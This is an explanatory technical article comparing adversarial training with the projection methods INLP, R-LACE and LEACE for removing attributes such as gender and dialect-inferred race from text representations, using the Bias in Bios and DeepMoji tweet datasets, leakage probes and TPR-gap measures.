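# Adversarial training compared with projection methods for removing an attribute from learned representations

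## What is being removed, and how the comparisons measure it

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for changing a neural network's internal vectors so that they no longer reveal a chosen property of the input. Researchers call this property a concept, or a protected attribute when the concern is discrimination. Typical examples are the gender of the person a text describes, the race of its author and, in studies of how language models work, a word's part of speech.

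A network that processes text first converts it into a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, called a representation. The part of the network that computes the representation is the encoder, and the later layers use only its output. In the simplest case, a single linear layer follows the encoder and scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers. Training the network for one task, such as predicting a person's profession from a short biography, does little to make the encoder discard other information in the text. The representation usually still contains information about gender, and because gender correlates with profession, the final layer can use it.

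The most common reason to remove an attribute is fairness. An employer who screens candidates with a classifier may want decisions that do not depend on gender or race. Leaving the attribute out of the input does not achieve this, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) point out in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, because other features can predict it. A second reason is privacy, since someone who obtains the vectors without the text could still recover facts about the author. A third comes from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. A model can use a concept only if its internal states carry information about it. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the projection methods, starts from this premise. Researchers can erase a concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes, which gives some evidence about whether the model relied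 on it.

The standard for removal depends on the motive. Fairness depends on what the final classifier does with the vector. Privacy is more demanding, because an outsider may train any classifier on the vectors, however complex. In an interpretability experiment, the erasure must remove very little besides the concept, since otherwise a change in behaviour could come from losing the concept or from losing something else.

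There are two main ways to remove a concept. Adversarial training changes the encoder while it learns. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the concept from the representation, and training penalises the encoder whenever the adversary succeeds. Post-hoc methods leave the trained encoder alone and edit the vectors it produces. The ones covered here (INLP, R-LACE and LEACE) all apply a linear projection, which flattens the vectors along chosen directions.

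### The two shared datasets

Two collections of text recur in the experiments that compare both approaches. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the first by searching sixteen crawls of the web for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. Removing duplicates left 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from professor (118,400) to rapper (1,406), with a median length of 72 tokens. The task is to predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence. They took each person's gender from the pronouns in the text. They acknowledge that a binary label erases people who do not fit it, and that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote the biographies.

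The same paper shows why editing the text is not enough to remove gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms", then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time with a simple word-count representation and 68.2% with a neural network, compared with 50% for random guessing. Words such as "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, as did many weaker correlates.

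Ravfogel et al. (2020), whose paper *Null It Out* introduced INLP, later collected the data again but recovered only 393,423 biographies because some of the originals had disappeared from the web. The comparisons usually cite this version. It keeps names and pronouns, so the vectors start out with explicit gender information.

The second collection consists of tweets. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, started from 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States sent in 2013 with their location attached. They matched each location to a census area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, averaged the racial composition of those areas for each user, and fitted a statistical model that associates each demographic group with a characteristic vocabulary. The model can rate a tweet from a largely Black area as unlike African-American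 English if its words are more typical of another group.

"Race" in these experiments is inferred from a tweet's location and wording. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figure a "rough proxy" and note that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African-American. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets whose label had a confidence above 80%, and they warn that this creates an extreme case in which the language itself strongly predicts the attribute. I would therefore read every tweet result as a test of how well a method hides dialect.

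The sentiment task also comes from Elazar and Goldberg. They collected tweets containing emoji from a positive or a negative list, discarded those with both kinds, labelled the rest by their emoji, and deleted the emoji from the text. The classifier has to predict the sentiment from the remaining text.

Most later work encodes the tweets with DeepMoji, which was trained on more than 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 common emoji each one contained. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, keep DeepMoji frozen and train two more layers on its 2,304-dimensional output. Adversarial training in that set-up can therefore change only those two layers, which is a narrower test than the phrase "change the encoder" suggests.

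The tweets are evenly split across the four combinations of dialect and sentiment, but researchers deliberately skew the training set. In Han and colleagues' version, 40% of the training tweets are happy and African-American English, 40% are sad and Standard American English, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The test set stays balanced. The skew encourages a model to predict sentiment from dialect. A model that did only that would get 80% of the training tweets right but only 50% of the test tweets.

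Elazar and Goldberg do this because real data often look this way. For example, a set of CVs may contain as many managers as non-managers but few women among the managers.

### Probes, leakage and chance

A probe is a classifier trained on the finished representations to predict the concept. It is separate from the adversary used during training, even when the two have the same architecture. If the probe predicts the concept on unseen examples better than a baseline that ignores the representations, the concept has leaked.

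The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, without using the vectors. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which introduced R-LACE, reports a baseline of 53.52% for gender on the biographies, where the two genders are unequal in number. A gender probe that scores 53.5% on the biographies is therefore no better than a constant guess, and one that scores 50% is worse. The baseline for profession is 30.0%, which is roughly the accuracy of answering "professor" every time. The baseline for race on the balanced tweets is 50%.

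Leakage here means the difference between the probe's accuracy and the majority baseline. A probe accuracy of 60% is ten points of leakage on the tweets and about six and a half on the biographies. Han and colleagues instead report raw accuracy as leakage, and Elazar and Goldberg use the term for both, so the same model has a leakage of 64.5 in one place and 14.5 in another.

The majority baseline also has a weakness on the biographies, because occupation partly predicts gender. In *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a model given only the occupation predicted gender correctly 62% of the time. A probe could almost match that figure by inferring the occupation from the vector and predicting the more common gender in that occupation, even if the vector held no other trace of gender. A good encoder preserves occupation, so a score in the high fifties or low sixties is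 hard to interpret, at least for a probe flexible enough to do this.

The same problem would be worse on the skewed tweets, because sentiment alone would predict race 80% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg avoid it by training and testing the probe on balanced data, even when the encoder learned from skewed data.

### Guardedness: removed from which classifiers?

If one probe fails to predict an attribute, a different probe might still succeed. The literature therefore defines removal relative to a class of classifiers, and this qualification applies even when a paper doesn't state it. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) call a set of vectors guarded for a concept, with respect to a class of classifiers, if no classifier in the class predicts the concept better than guessing the majority label. When the class contains all linear classifiers, the condition is called linear guardedness.

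For example, the vectors might be points on a plane, with the women in a tight cluster and an equal number of men in a ring around it, both groups having the same centre. A probe with a circular boundary would separate them perfectly, but a linear probe is limited to a straight line, and ordinary training would not find a useful one.

*LEACE* defines an attribute as guarded when no probe in a given class of classifiers achieves a lower loss (the penalty that training minimises) than the best constant guess. It proves that, for linear classifiers and the usual convex losses, this condition holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

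The 2020 and 2023 definitions are close but not equivalent. In the ring example, a line just beside the cluster would put all the women and about half the men on the correct sides, giving an accuracy near 75%, well above the baseline. Training a logistic regression would not produce that line, because its loss is worse than that of a constant guess. In practice, then, linear guardedness is a claim about linear probes trained in the standard way, and the rest of the comparison uses the term in that sense.

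Whether linear guardedness is enough depends on which layers process the edited vectors. If the vectors go straight into a single linear layer, only that layer has to be unable to recover the attribute, and Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP for this case. If nonlinear layers follow, the guarantee no longer holds.

The 2020 paper also points out that guardedness holds only on average over a whole dataset, so gender may be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among those of nurses. The paper therefore fits each of INLP's successive classifiers on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession.

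### Task accuracy and the TPR gap

Probes measure what the vectors contain, and two other measures describe how the finished classifier behaves. The first, task accuracy, is the share of test examples for which the classifier gives the right profession or sentiment. A drop in task accuracy after removal shows how much useful information the removal destroyed.

The TPR gap measures unequal treatment. The true positive rate, or TPR, for women surgeons is the share of women who really are surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. Subtract the rate for men and you have the gap for that profession:

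Gap(surgeon) = TPR(women, surgeon) − TPR(men, surgeon)

De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-count classifier recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons in the test data and 71% of the male surgeons, a gap of −0.165. Women made up 14.6% of all the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter relying on it would have made an existing imbalance worse.

The 28 professions give 28 gaps, some positive and some negative, which would cancel in a plain average. Researchers therefore use the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap. In an example with only three professions, surgeons have their real gap of −0.165, while nurses and teachers have invented gaps of +0.10 and +0.02. The plain average is −0.015, which makes the gaps look small. The root mean square is √((0.0272 + 0.0100 + 0.0004) / 3), or about 0.11.

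This summary weights every profession equally, so rappers count as much as professors. The test set has only about 350 rapper biographies, a quarter of the 1,406 total, and fewer for the rarer gender, so some of the 28 gaps are noisy. For the tweets, which have two sentiments, Han and colleagues report the TPR gap and the matching gap in the true negative rate.

The TPR gap is meaningful only alongside task accuracy, because a classifier that answers at random has a gap of zero. Low leakage does not guarantee a small gap in general, though Elazar and Goldberg prove that it does in their balanced set-up, where a guarded classifier also satisfies several standard fairness criteria. Outside that set-up, the 2020 INLP paper claims only a correlation, and Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) call the connection "not clear cut".

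### Leakage from the vector and from the output

Han and colleagues train one linear probe on the last hidden vector, the list of numbers just before the final layer, and another on the model's output, the scores it assigns to happy and sad. For a model with no debiasing, the first probe recovered race 85.6% of the time and the second 70.1%, compared with a baseline of 50%.

The output is a function of the hidden vector, so it cannot contain information about race that the vector lacks. It can contain much less, because the final layer may put no weight on the directions that encode race. The hidden vector is the relevant thing to measure for privacy, and the output is the main thing to measure for biased decisions, so a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

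The ideal probe accuracy at the output also depends on the dataset. On balanced tweets, the output of a perfect sentiment classifier would reveal nothing about race, but a probe could correctly predict gender about 62% of the time from the output of a perfect profession classifier on the biographies, because men and women are unevenly distributed across the professions.

### Why figures from different papers do not line up

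Papers that name the same dataset often have different starting points. The table gives these, before any debiasing, for three papers used in later sections. BERT is a widely used pretrained language model, and "frozen" means the researchers did not train it further.

| Data and model | Source | Task accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, frozen BERT | Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020 | 80.9% | 0.184 (root mean square) |
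| Biographies, frozen BERT | Ravfogel and colleagues, 2022 | 79.1% | 0.145 (root mean square) |
| Tweets, DeepMoji, 80% skew | Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020 | 84% | 0.45 |
| Tweets, DeepMoji, 80% skew | Han and colleagues, 2021 | 71.6% | 0.318 |

The gap differs by about a fifth between the two BERT rows, even though both papers have the same lead author and use the same dataset and model. This may be partly because the later paper compresses the vectors to 300 dimensions before erasing anything.

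For the tweets, the difference more likely comes from the test set. Han and colleagues test on balanced data. In the 2020 paper, accuracy rose from 76% to 84% as the skew grew, which is what one would expect if the test tweets were also skewed and relying on dialect improved predictions.

The data splits also vary. De-Arteaga and colleagues put 65% of the biographies into training, 10% into validation and 25% into testing, with the same mix of occupations in each. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) uses a random 70/15/15 split of the same texts. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has 257,478 biographies in its training split, compared with 255,710 in the 2020 INLP paper.

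Papers also use different probes. Elazar and Goldberg recovered race from DeepMoji's vectors with 84.7% accuracy using a small neural network, while Han and colleagues got 92.1% with a linear classifier on their own sample of tweets. The more flexible probe did worse, so the sample or the training details must account for some of the difference. If one paper reports 60% leakage and another reports 65%, those figures therefore can't show which method removed more. The reliable comparisons are those in which one team ran both approaches on the same vectors with the same probe.

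## The case for adversarial training: change the encoder while it learns

Adversarial training came to attribute removal from domain adaptation, the problem of making a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained image classifiers on labelled pictures from one source for use on unlabelled pictures from another. They reasoned that this should work if the encoder produced similar vectors for both sources. To measure the similarity, they trained a second classifier to tell the sources apart, and they trained the encoder to make that classifier fail. In one test, the labelled images were plain handwritten digits and the unlabelled images were digits blended with patches of colour photographs. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the blended digits from 57.5% to 81.5%, while a model trained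 on labelled blended digits reached 98.9%.

If the second classifier predicts a person's gender instead of a picture's source, the same procedure removes a protected attribute. Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied it to fairness in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, and trace the general idea to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Most earlier work had built fairness into a particular classifier. Edwards and Storkey wanted fair vectors that any later classifier could use, so that one party could take responsibility for fairness and another could build the best predictor.

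### The objective

The task classifier and the adversary both take the encoder's vector as input. Each has a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. With two groups, an adversary that always gives each group a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69.

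The parts then have different goals:

Encoder and task classifier: minimise L(task) − λ × L(adversary)

Adversary: minimise L(adversary)

Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts relative to the task loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Without the task loss, the encoder could satisfy the objective by producing the same vector for every input, which Edwards and Storkey call the trivial solution.

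Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, analysed this game assuming networks of unlimited capacity and an optimal adversary. Under these assumptions, the encoder minimises the remaining uncertainty about the task label minus λ times the remaining uncertainty about the attribute. If the attribute is unrelated to the task, as in their example of lighting in face recognition, the encoder can fully achieve both goals, predicting the label and hiding the attribute, and λ does not affect the final result. If the attribute helps to predict the label, the goals compete and λ determines the compromise. This is the case for the biographies, because gender partly predicts occupation.

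In practice λ matters even when the goals do not compete, and good values vary a lot. Xie and colleagues used 1 for their fairness tasks and 8 for translation. *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (Li, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) used 0.001. On the tweets, Han and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.01 to about 1 reduced the gaps between groups and increased accuracy, but raising it above about 16 made the model more biased again.

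### One training step

The encoder and the adversary need opposite updates from the same loss. Ganin and Lempitsky do this by placing a gradient reversal layer, which has no trainable weights, between the encoder and the adversary. One training step on a batch of tweets works as follows.

1. The encoder computes a vector for each tweet. The task classifier receives it directly, and the adversary receives it through the reversal layer, which does not change it on the way forward.
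2. The program computes the two losses, one for sentiment and one for race.
3. Backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the losses. The adversary's weights get the usual gradient. When the adversary's gradient reaches the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by −λ and passes it to the encoder.
4. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the one from the task classifier, and all three parts update their weights together.

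For example, suppose the vector is a single number h, and the adversary computes the probability that a tweet is African-American English as σ(a × h), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If h = 1 and a = 2 for one such tweet, the adversary gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88, so its loss is 0.13. The gradient of that loss with respect to h is (0.88 − 1) × 2 = −0.24. Training moves against the gradient, so without reversal it would raise h and make the attribute easier to predict. Reversal with λ = 1 gives the encoder a gradient of +0.24 instead, so it lowers h. The adversary's weight a gets an unreversed gradient of −0.12, so it rises and the adversary becomes more confident.

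Early in training the adversary has learned little and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise λ gradually from 0 to 1, reaching about 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 at the halfway point. Edwards and Storkey alternate updates instead of using a reversal layer, training the adversary on one batch and the rest of the model on the next. They describe a difficulty that affects both versions. The encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is very good and uninformative ones if it is very poor.

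### Why change the encoder at all

An adversary can be nonlinear. In the earlier example, where the women form a tight cluster inside a ring of men, a small neural network can learn the circular boundary, and the reversed gradient then pushes the encoder to break up that pattern. Edwards and Storkey show that, for any classifier in the adversary's family, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions is bounded by how well the best adversary in the family separates the groups. If the best adversary cannot separate them at all, every classifier in the family gives both groups positive decisions at the same rate. This guarantee depends on having the best adversary, though, and Edwards and Storkey concede that it is unrealistic to expect to train one to its optimum at every step.

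Adversarial training also lets the encoder reorganise what it learns. If one direction in the vector carries both dialect and some of the sentiment, deleting that direction removes both, whereas an encoder still in training can learn to put the sentiment elsewhere. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, use this reasoning to explain why INLP, which never updates the model, gave the worst trade-off in their experiments.

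Adversarial training also removes the attribute while the encoder learns the task, so the task loss penalises the encoder for discarding information that helps with the task. Xie and colleagues tested this on standard fairness datasets. On one with 45,222 people, where the attribute was age, their model's task accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 81.3% and 82.3% for two earlier methods of learning fair representations. A logistic regression trained afterwards on any of the three representations could predict age no better than the majority baseline. This supports joint training over those two methods, but the probe was linear, so the test did not show whether a nonlinear adversary protects against nonlinear probes.

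Li and colleagues found that training a part-of-speech tagger to hide the author's gender and age could even raise its accuracy. The difference in accuracy between authors over 45 and under 35 fell from 1.5 points to 0.3, and accuracy went up for both groups. This test used only 600 sentences of labelled reviews, so small differences mean little. A stronger result came from African-American English text that the tagger had not seen in training, where average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.0%. Li and colleagues suspect that the adversary works as a regulariser, discouraging the model from relying on quirks of the training data.

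Finally, the user can discard the adversary after training. Han and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the final model then has exactly the same form as one trained without an adversary. This is convenient but not a decisive advantage over projection. When a linear projection feeds a single linear layer, an engineer can multiply the two matrices once, which also leaves nothing extra to run.

### Several adversaries that must differ

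A single adversary may find only one of the ways in which a vector encodes race. One remedy is to train several and reward the encoder for raising their average loss, but starting them from different random weights does not guarantee that they learn different things. Han and colleagues found that adversaries in a plain ensemble tend to converge on similar solutions.

Their 2021 method adds a difference loss. Each adversary first turns the encoder's vectors into its own hidden vectors, with 256 numbers per tweet, and then predicts race from those. For every pair of adversaries, the method multiplies the two sets of hidden vectors together, squares every entry of the resulting matrix and adds them up:

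L(diff) = λ(diff) × Σ ‖Hᵢᵀ Hⱼ‖², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

Hᵢ contains adversary i's hidden vectors for the batch. The sum is zero when the adversaries' hidden units are orthogonal, meaning no unit of one adversary overlaps with any unit of another. Training penalizes adversaries that learn the same features, which encourages each to detect a different trace of race.

With three adversaries, the difference loss reduced the TPR gap on the tweets from 12.0 points for the plain ensemble to 8.4. The standard deviation over ten runs fell from 3.5 to 1.8, so training also became more predictable. The plain ensemble had barely improved on a single adversary, whose gap was 13.0, which suggests that the gain came from making the adversaries differ rather than from using more of them. Setting the weight on the difference loss too high makes the adversaries poor at predicting race, which hurts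 both accuracy and fairness.

Han and colleagues treated this as the state-of-the-art adversarial method in their 2022 paper and used it as a baseline. They also proposed strengthening an adversary by giving it the task label as an extra input. It can then look for traces of gender among nurses or among surgeons separately, which a standard adversary has no direct way to do. A single adversary with this addition did about as well as the diverse ensemble.

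### The objection: a failing adversary does not prove that the attribute is gone

The main objection is that the encoder may fool its current adversary without removing any information about the attribute. Suppose a one-dimensional h is +1 for every African-American English tweet and −1 for every Standard American English tweet. The same adversary as before, with a = 2, classifies them all correctly. If the encoder then flips the sign of h, the adversary gets every tweet wrong. But a fresh probe trained on the new vectors learns the opposite rule and scores 100%, because the vectors contain exactly as much information about race as they did before.

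The objective favours this outcome in the short run, because the adversary is confidently wrong after the flip and its loss is 2.13, whereas its loss would be only 0.69 if the encoder removed the attribute by setting h to 0. Roy and Boddeti (2019) point out more generally in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* that a confidently wrong prediction is still informative, and that training which stops short of equilibrium can end in such a state. In real training the adversary would learn the new rule and the encoder would have to change again. Larger networks can evade the adversary in many less obvious ways, such as moving the information into directions that the current adversary does not use.

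Elazar and Goldberg looked for this problem in practice. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word, on two tasks: predicting sentiment and predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. An adversary tried to predict race, gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. In every setting the adversary's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance on this balanced data. The new probes did better:

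| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary in training | Probe accuracy, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training reduced leakage in every row but never eliminated it. In the sentiment and race case, the adversary scored 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, while the new probe scored 56.0%. The probe reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in training. Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had removed the attributes only from the training tweets, but probes could recover them from those tweets too. Rare words are one likely cause. The tweets that probes consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which may have received too few updates for the encoder to neutralise them.

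The gender and age rows need a qualification. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, tested the probes on tweets from other collections and on other kinds of text (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, 2019). On two other Twitter samples, the gender probe for the adversarially trained model scored only 50.7% and 52.6%. Even the leakage from the model without an adversary largely disappeared, so most of it probably reflected accidental patterns in one sample. They did not retest race, and they say the original warning that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute still holds.

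That warning applies to earlier successes. Li and colleagues reported that a classifier identified a reviewer's country 53.4% of the time without adversarial training and 28.1% with it, when guessing would give 20%. But they measured this with the adversary from training. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) criticises this practice because it can overestimate privacy, and trains a new classifier from scratch instead.

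### The replies

One reply is to use a stronger adversary. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) suggests training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries, because the result depends heavily on the adversary's strength. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged their adversary from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000, which helped for gender and age, though at different sizes, but not for race with the sentiment task. Restarting the adversary at regular intervals did not help. When they raised λ to 5, the sentiment classifier fell to chance.

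Ensembles of adversaries have a better record. Using five lowered the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's race probe from 56.0% to 54.8%, although using two raised it and with ten the network could not learn the task. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) found larger effects on a different kind of bias in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Their models judge whether one sentence follows from another, but the second sentence alone often reveals the answer because of how annotators wrote it. After training, they froze the encoder, trained 20 new classifiers on the second sentence's vector and reported the best score. With 2,048-dimensional vectors, it was 66% with no adversary, 62% with one and 53% with twenty. Guessing would give about 34%, so much of the bias remained. With 256 dimensions, a single adversary lowered the score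 to 44%, and adding more made almost no difference. Nonlinear adversaries did not always work better than linear ones, which weakens the argument that a flexible adversary is enough to give protection.

Roy and Boddeti train the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible instead of as wrong as possible. In the one-dimensional example, the best choice is then h = 0, which removes the attribute, and flipping the sign gains nothing. But an encoder with more dimensions could still keep the attribute in a dimension that the current adversary ignores. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) also trains its encoder to maximise the adversaries' uncertainty.

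*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) also gives a theoretical reply, proving that under certain conditions training converges without leaking the attribute. Xie and colleagues' equilibrium implies the same when the task and the attribute are unrelated, but it assumes unlimited capacity and a perfect adversary, whereas the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments was a network with one hidden layer.

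The last reply is that some experiments let too little of the encoder change. When Han and colleagues trained adversarially with DeepMoji frozen, a linear probe on the last hidden vector recovered race almost as well as before. They conclude that the whole pretrained encoder needs adversarial fine-tuning "to have any chance" of producing an unbiased representation, but they did not run that experiment. Elazar and Goldberg trained their entire encoder against the adversary, and their probes still recovered race, so fine-tuning may be necessary in Han and colleagues' setup but is unlikely to be enough by itself.

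## The case for projection: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

When an adversary fails at the end of training, the representation may still contain the attribute. Projection methods avoid this uncertainty by keeping the encoder fixed. Researchers choose a class of classifiers, then look for the smallest edit to the vectors that makes every classifier in the class fail. They reached an exact solution for linear classifiers in three steps between 2020 and 2023.

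When Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP in 2020, they gave two reasons for not retraining the encoder. First, adversarial networks are "notoriously hard to train", and Elazar and Goldberg had shown that an attribute can remain in a representation even when the adversary fails to predict it. Second, adversarial training needs a main task, which some representations do not have, such as pretrained word embeddings, which are tables with one vector per word.

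Before INLP, in 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from word embeddings by projecting out directions computed from pairs such as "he" and "she". Their method assumes people can guess how the vectors encode gender, whereas INLP learns the directions from labelled data, as an adversary does. In the 2020 INLP paper, a linear classifier still recognised a word's gender bias 80.7% of the time after the removal of ten hand-picked directions, and 54.4% of the time after the removal of ten learned ones.

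INLP targets linear classifiers because most classification networks end in a linear layer. Ravfogel and colleagues train the network normally, freeze it, compute a projection on the encoder's output, and retrain only the last layer on the projected vectors.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) measures guardedness by the lowest cross-entropy loss that a constant guess can achieve minus the lowest loss that a linear classifier can achieve using the vectors. The vectors are guarded if the difference is below a chosen small threshold.

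### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, for each biography, and half the biographies describe women. The women's vectors have the mean (1, 0) and the men's have the mean (−1, 0). Across all the biographies, each number has a variance of 2, and the covariance between them is 1:

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

On average, only x₁ differs between the groups. But x₂ helps a classifier because it rises and falls with x₁ for reasons unrelated to gender, so subtracting some of it cancels part of the noise in x₁. The least-squares classifier scores each biography with 2x₁ − x₂. If each group is normally distributed, classifying by this score gets gender right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for x₁ alone.

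An edit should have a small mean squared change, which is the average squared distance between a vector and its edited version. Replacing every vector with (0, 0) would remove gender along with everything else, with a mean squared change of 2 + 2 = 4.

### INLP: project out the classifier's direction and repeat

For an attribute with two values, INLP works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Its weights form a vector w, and apart from a constant its score for an input x is the dot product w·x.
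2. Compute the projection P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw), which subtracts from each vector its component along w. Every projected vector has w·(Px) = 0, so this classifier now gives the same answer for every input.
3. Apply P to all the vectors and train a new classifier on the result.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than the majority baseline, then return the product of all the projections.

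The vectors with w·x = 0 form the classifier's nullspace, which gives INLP its name. If the attribute has more than two values, the classifier has one row of weights per value, and each round removes all of those directions. The projection is orthogonal, so it moves each vector to the nearest point in the nullspace. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore describe each round as the least harmful way to remove the information that this classifier used.

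In the example, the first round removes the direction (2, −1). The women's mean (1, 0) has a component of (0.8, −0.4) along that direction, so subtracting it leaves (0.2, 0.4). The men's mean moves to (−0.2, −0.4). The two means are still 0.89 apart, down from 2. All the projected vectors lie on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and a new classifier that uses the position along this line is right about 61% of the time.

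INLP therefore needs a second round, but after the first, all the vectors lie on a line. Removing the line's direction moves every vector to (0, 0). The first round changes the vectors by 1.2 and the second by 2.8, which adds up to the full change of 4.

One round is not enough because the classifier's weights don't point along the difference between the groups. The groups differ along (1, 0), but the classifier uses x₂ to cancel noise, so its weights point along (2, −1). Removing that direction makes the classifier's score useless but leaves the part of the group difference perpendicular to it.

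A two-dimensional example exaggerates the damage, because real representations have hundreds of dimensions and each round removes only one when the attribute has two values. But the number of removed dimensions grows with each round, and Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds on word embeddings and 300 on BERT's vectors for the biographies.

The choice of classifier can make the problem worse. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, examine the support vector machine, the main classifier in the INLP experiments. When it can separate the groups, it puts the boundary in the middle of the widest gap between them, so its weights depend only on the points at the edges of that gap. Projecting out those weights guarantees that no linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly, but the best one may still make only a single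 error, and most of the two groups can remain far apart.

The 2020 paper proves that INLP's successive linear classifiers are orthogonal if they are trained with a convex loss and their weights start from zero. Every gradient step adds multiples of the input vectors to the weights. After the first round, no input has any component along the first classifier's weights, so the second classifier never acquires one. The product of the projections is therefore itself a projection, onto the vectors that every classifier scores as zero. In practice, INLP computes this projection from the collected weights, since multiplying hundreds of matrices would accumulate rounding errors.

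A single round also changes the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w, so two equally male-biased words stay exactly as far apart as they were. But this bound applies to each round separately, and small changes can add up to a large one over hundreds of rounds.

### R-LACE: the adversarial game with a limited eraser

In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues returned to the adversarial objective but restricted what could do the erasing. R-LACE solves

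min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is a vector, yₙ is its concept label, θ contains the weights of a linear classifier, and P is an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. The optimisation adjusts θ to reduce the classifier's loss and P to increase it. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as a special case of adversarial training. The projection replaces the trainable encoder, which may have millions of weights. They call the projection the "adversary", a term that work on adversarial training uses for the classifier.

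This objective does not include the main task. Adversarial training protects useful information through the task loss, which λ balances against the adversary's loss. R-LACE protects it by limiting k, the number of dimensions removed, because a projection that removes one dimension leaves all the others unchanged. The paper recommends the smallest k that raises the classifier's loss to its maximum.

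If the classifier is a linear regression and the labels have mean zero, the game has an exact solution with k = 1. If X is the matrix whose rows are the vectors and y is the vector of labels, the direction to remove is Xᵀy, which is proportional to the covariance between the vectors and the labels. After this direction is removed, no feature covaries with the label, so the best regression weights are zero and the mean squared error equals the variance of y. No projection could force a larger error, because the regression can always set its weights to zero.

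This solution also shows that INLP can remove more than necessary. With a regression classifier, INLP's first round removes the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which generally point in a different direction from Xᵀy. The two directions are the same when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because XᵀX then only rescales the vector.

In the example, Xᵀy points along (1, 0). Removing that direction maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), which puts both means at (0, 0) in a single round. This removes the variance of x₁, which is 2, half of what INLP removed. INLP is optimal for some other objectives, including partial least squares, a regression method that finds directions of high covariance without correcting for correlations between features.

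For logistic regression, the paper gives no formula and uses gradient descent instead. The search is difficult because projections do not form a convex set, meaning that the average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging the projection that removes x₁ with the one that removes x₂ gives a matrix that halves both x₁ and x₂ and removes neither. R-LACE allows such averages during the search, which is why its name includes "relaxed".

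The enlarged set is called the Fantope. It contains every symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches its characteristic directions, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k, where D is the number of dimensions. An eigenvalue of 1 keeps a direction, 0 removes it, and anything between shrinks it. (The paper prints the sum as k, but that is the value for projections that keep k dimensions.) The search alternates between two kinds of update:

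1. With P fixed, take gradient steps on θ to reduce the classification loss.
2. With θ fixed, take gradient steps on P to increase the loss. After each step, average P with its transpose to make it symmetric, then return it to the nearest point in the Fantope. This means shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1, with the shift chosen to give the right sum.

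At the end, R-LACE keeps the D − k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which turns P back into a true projection.

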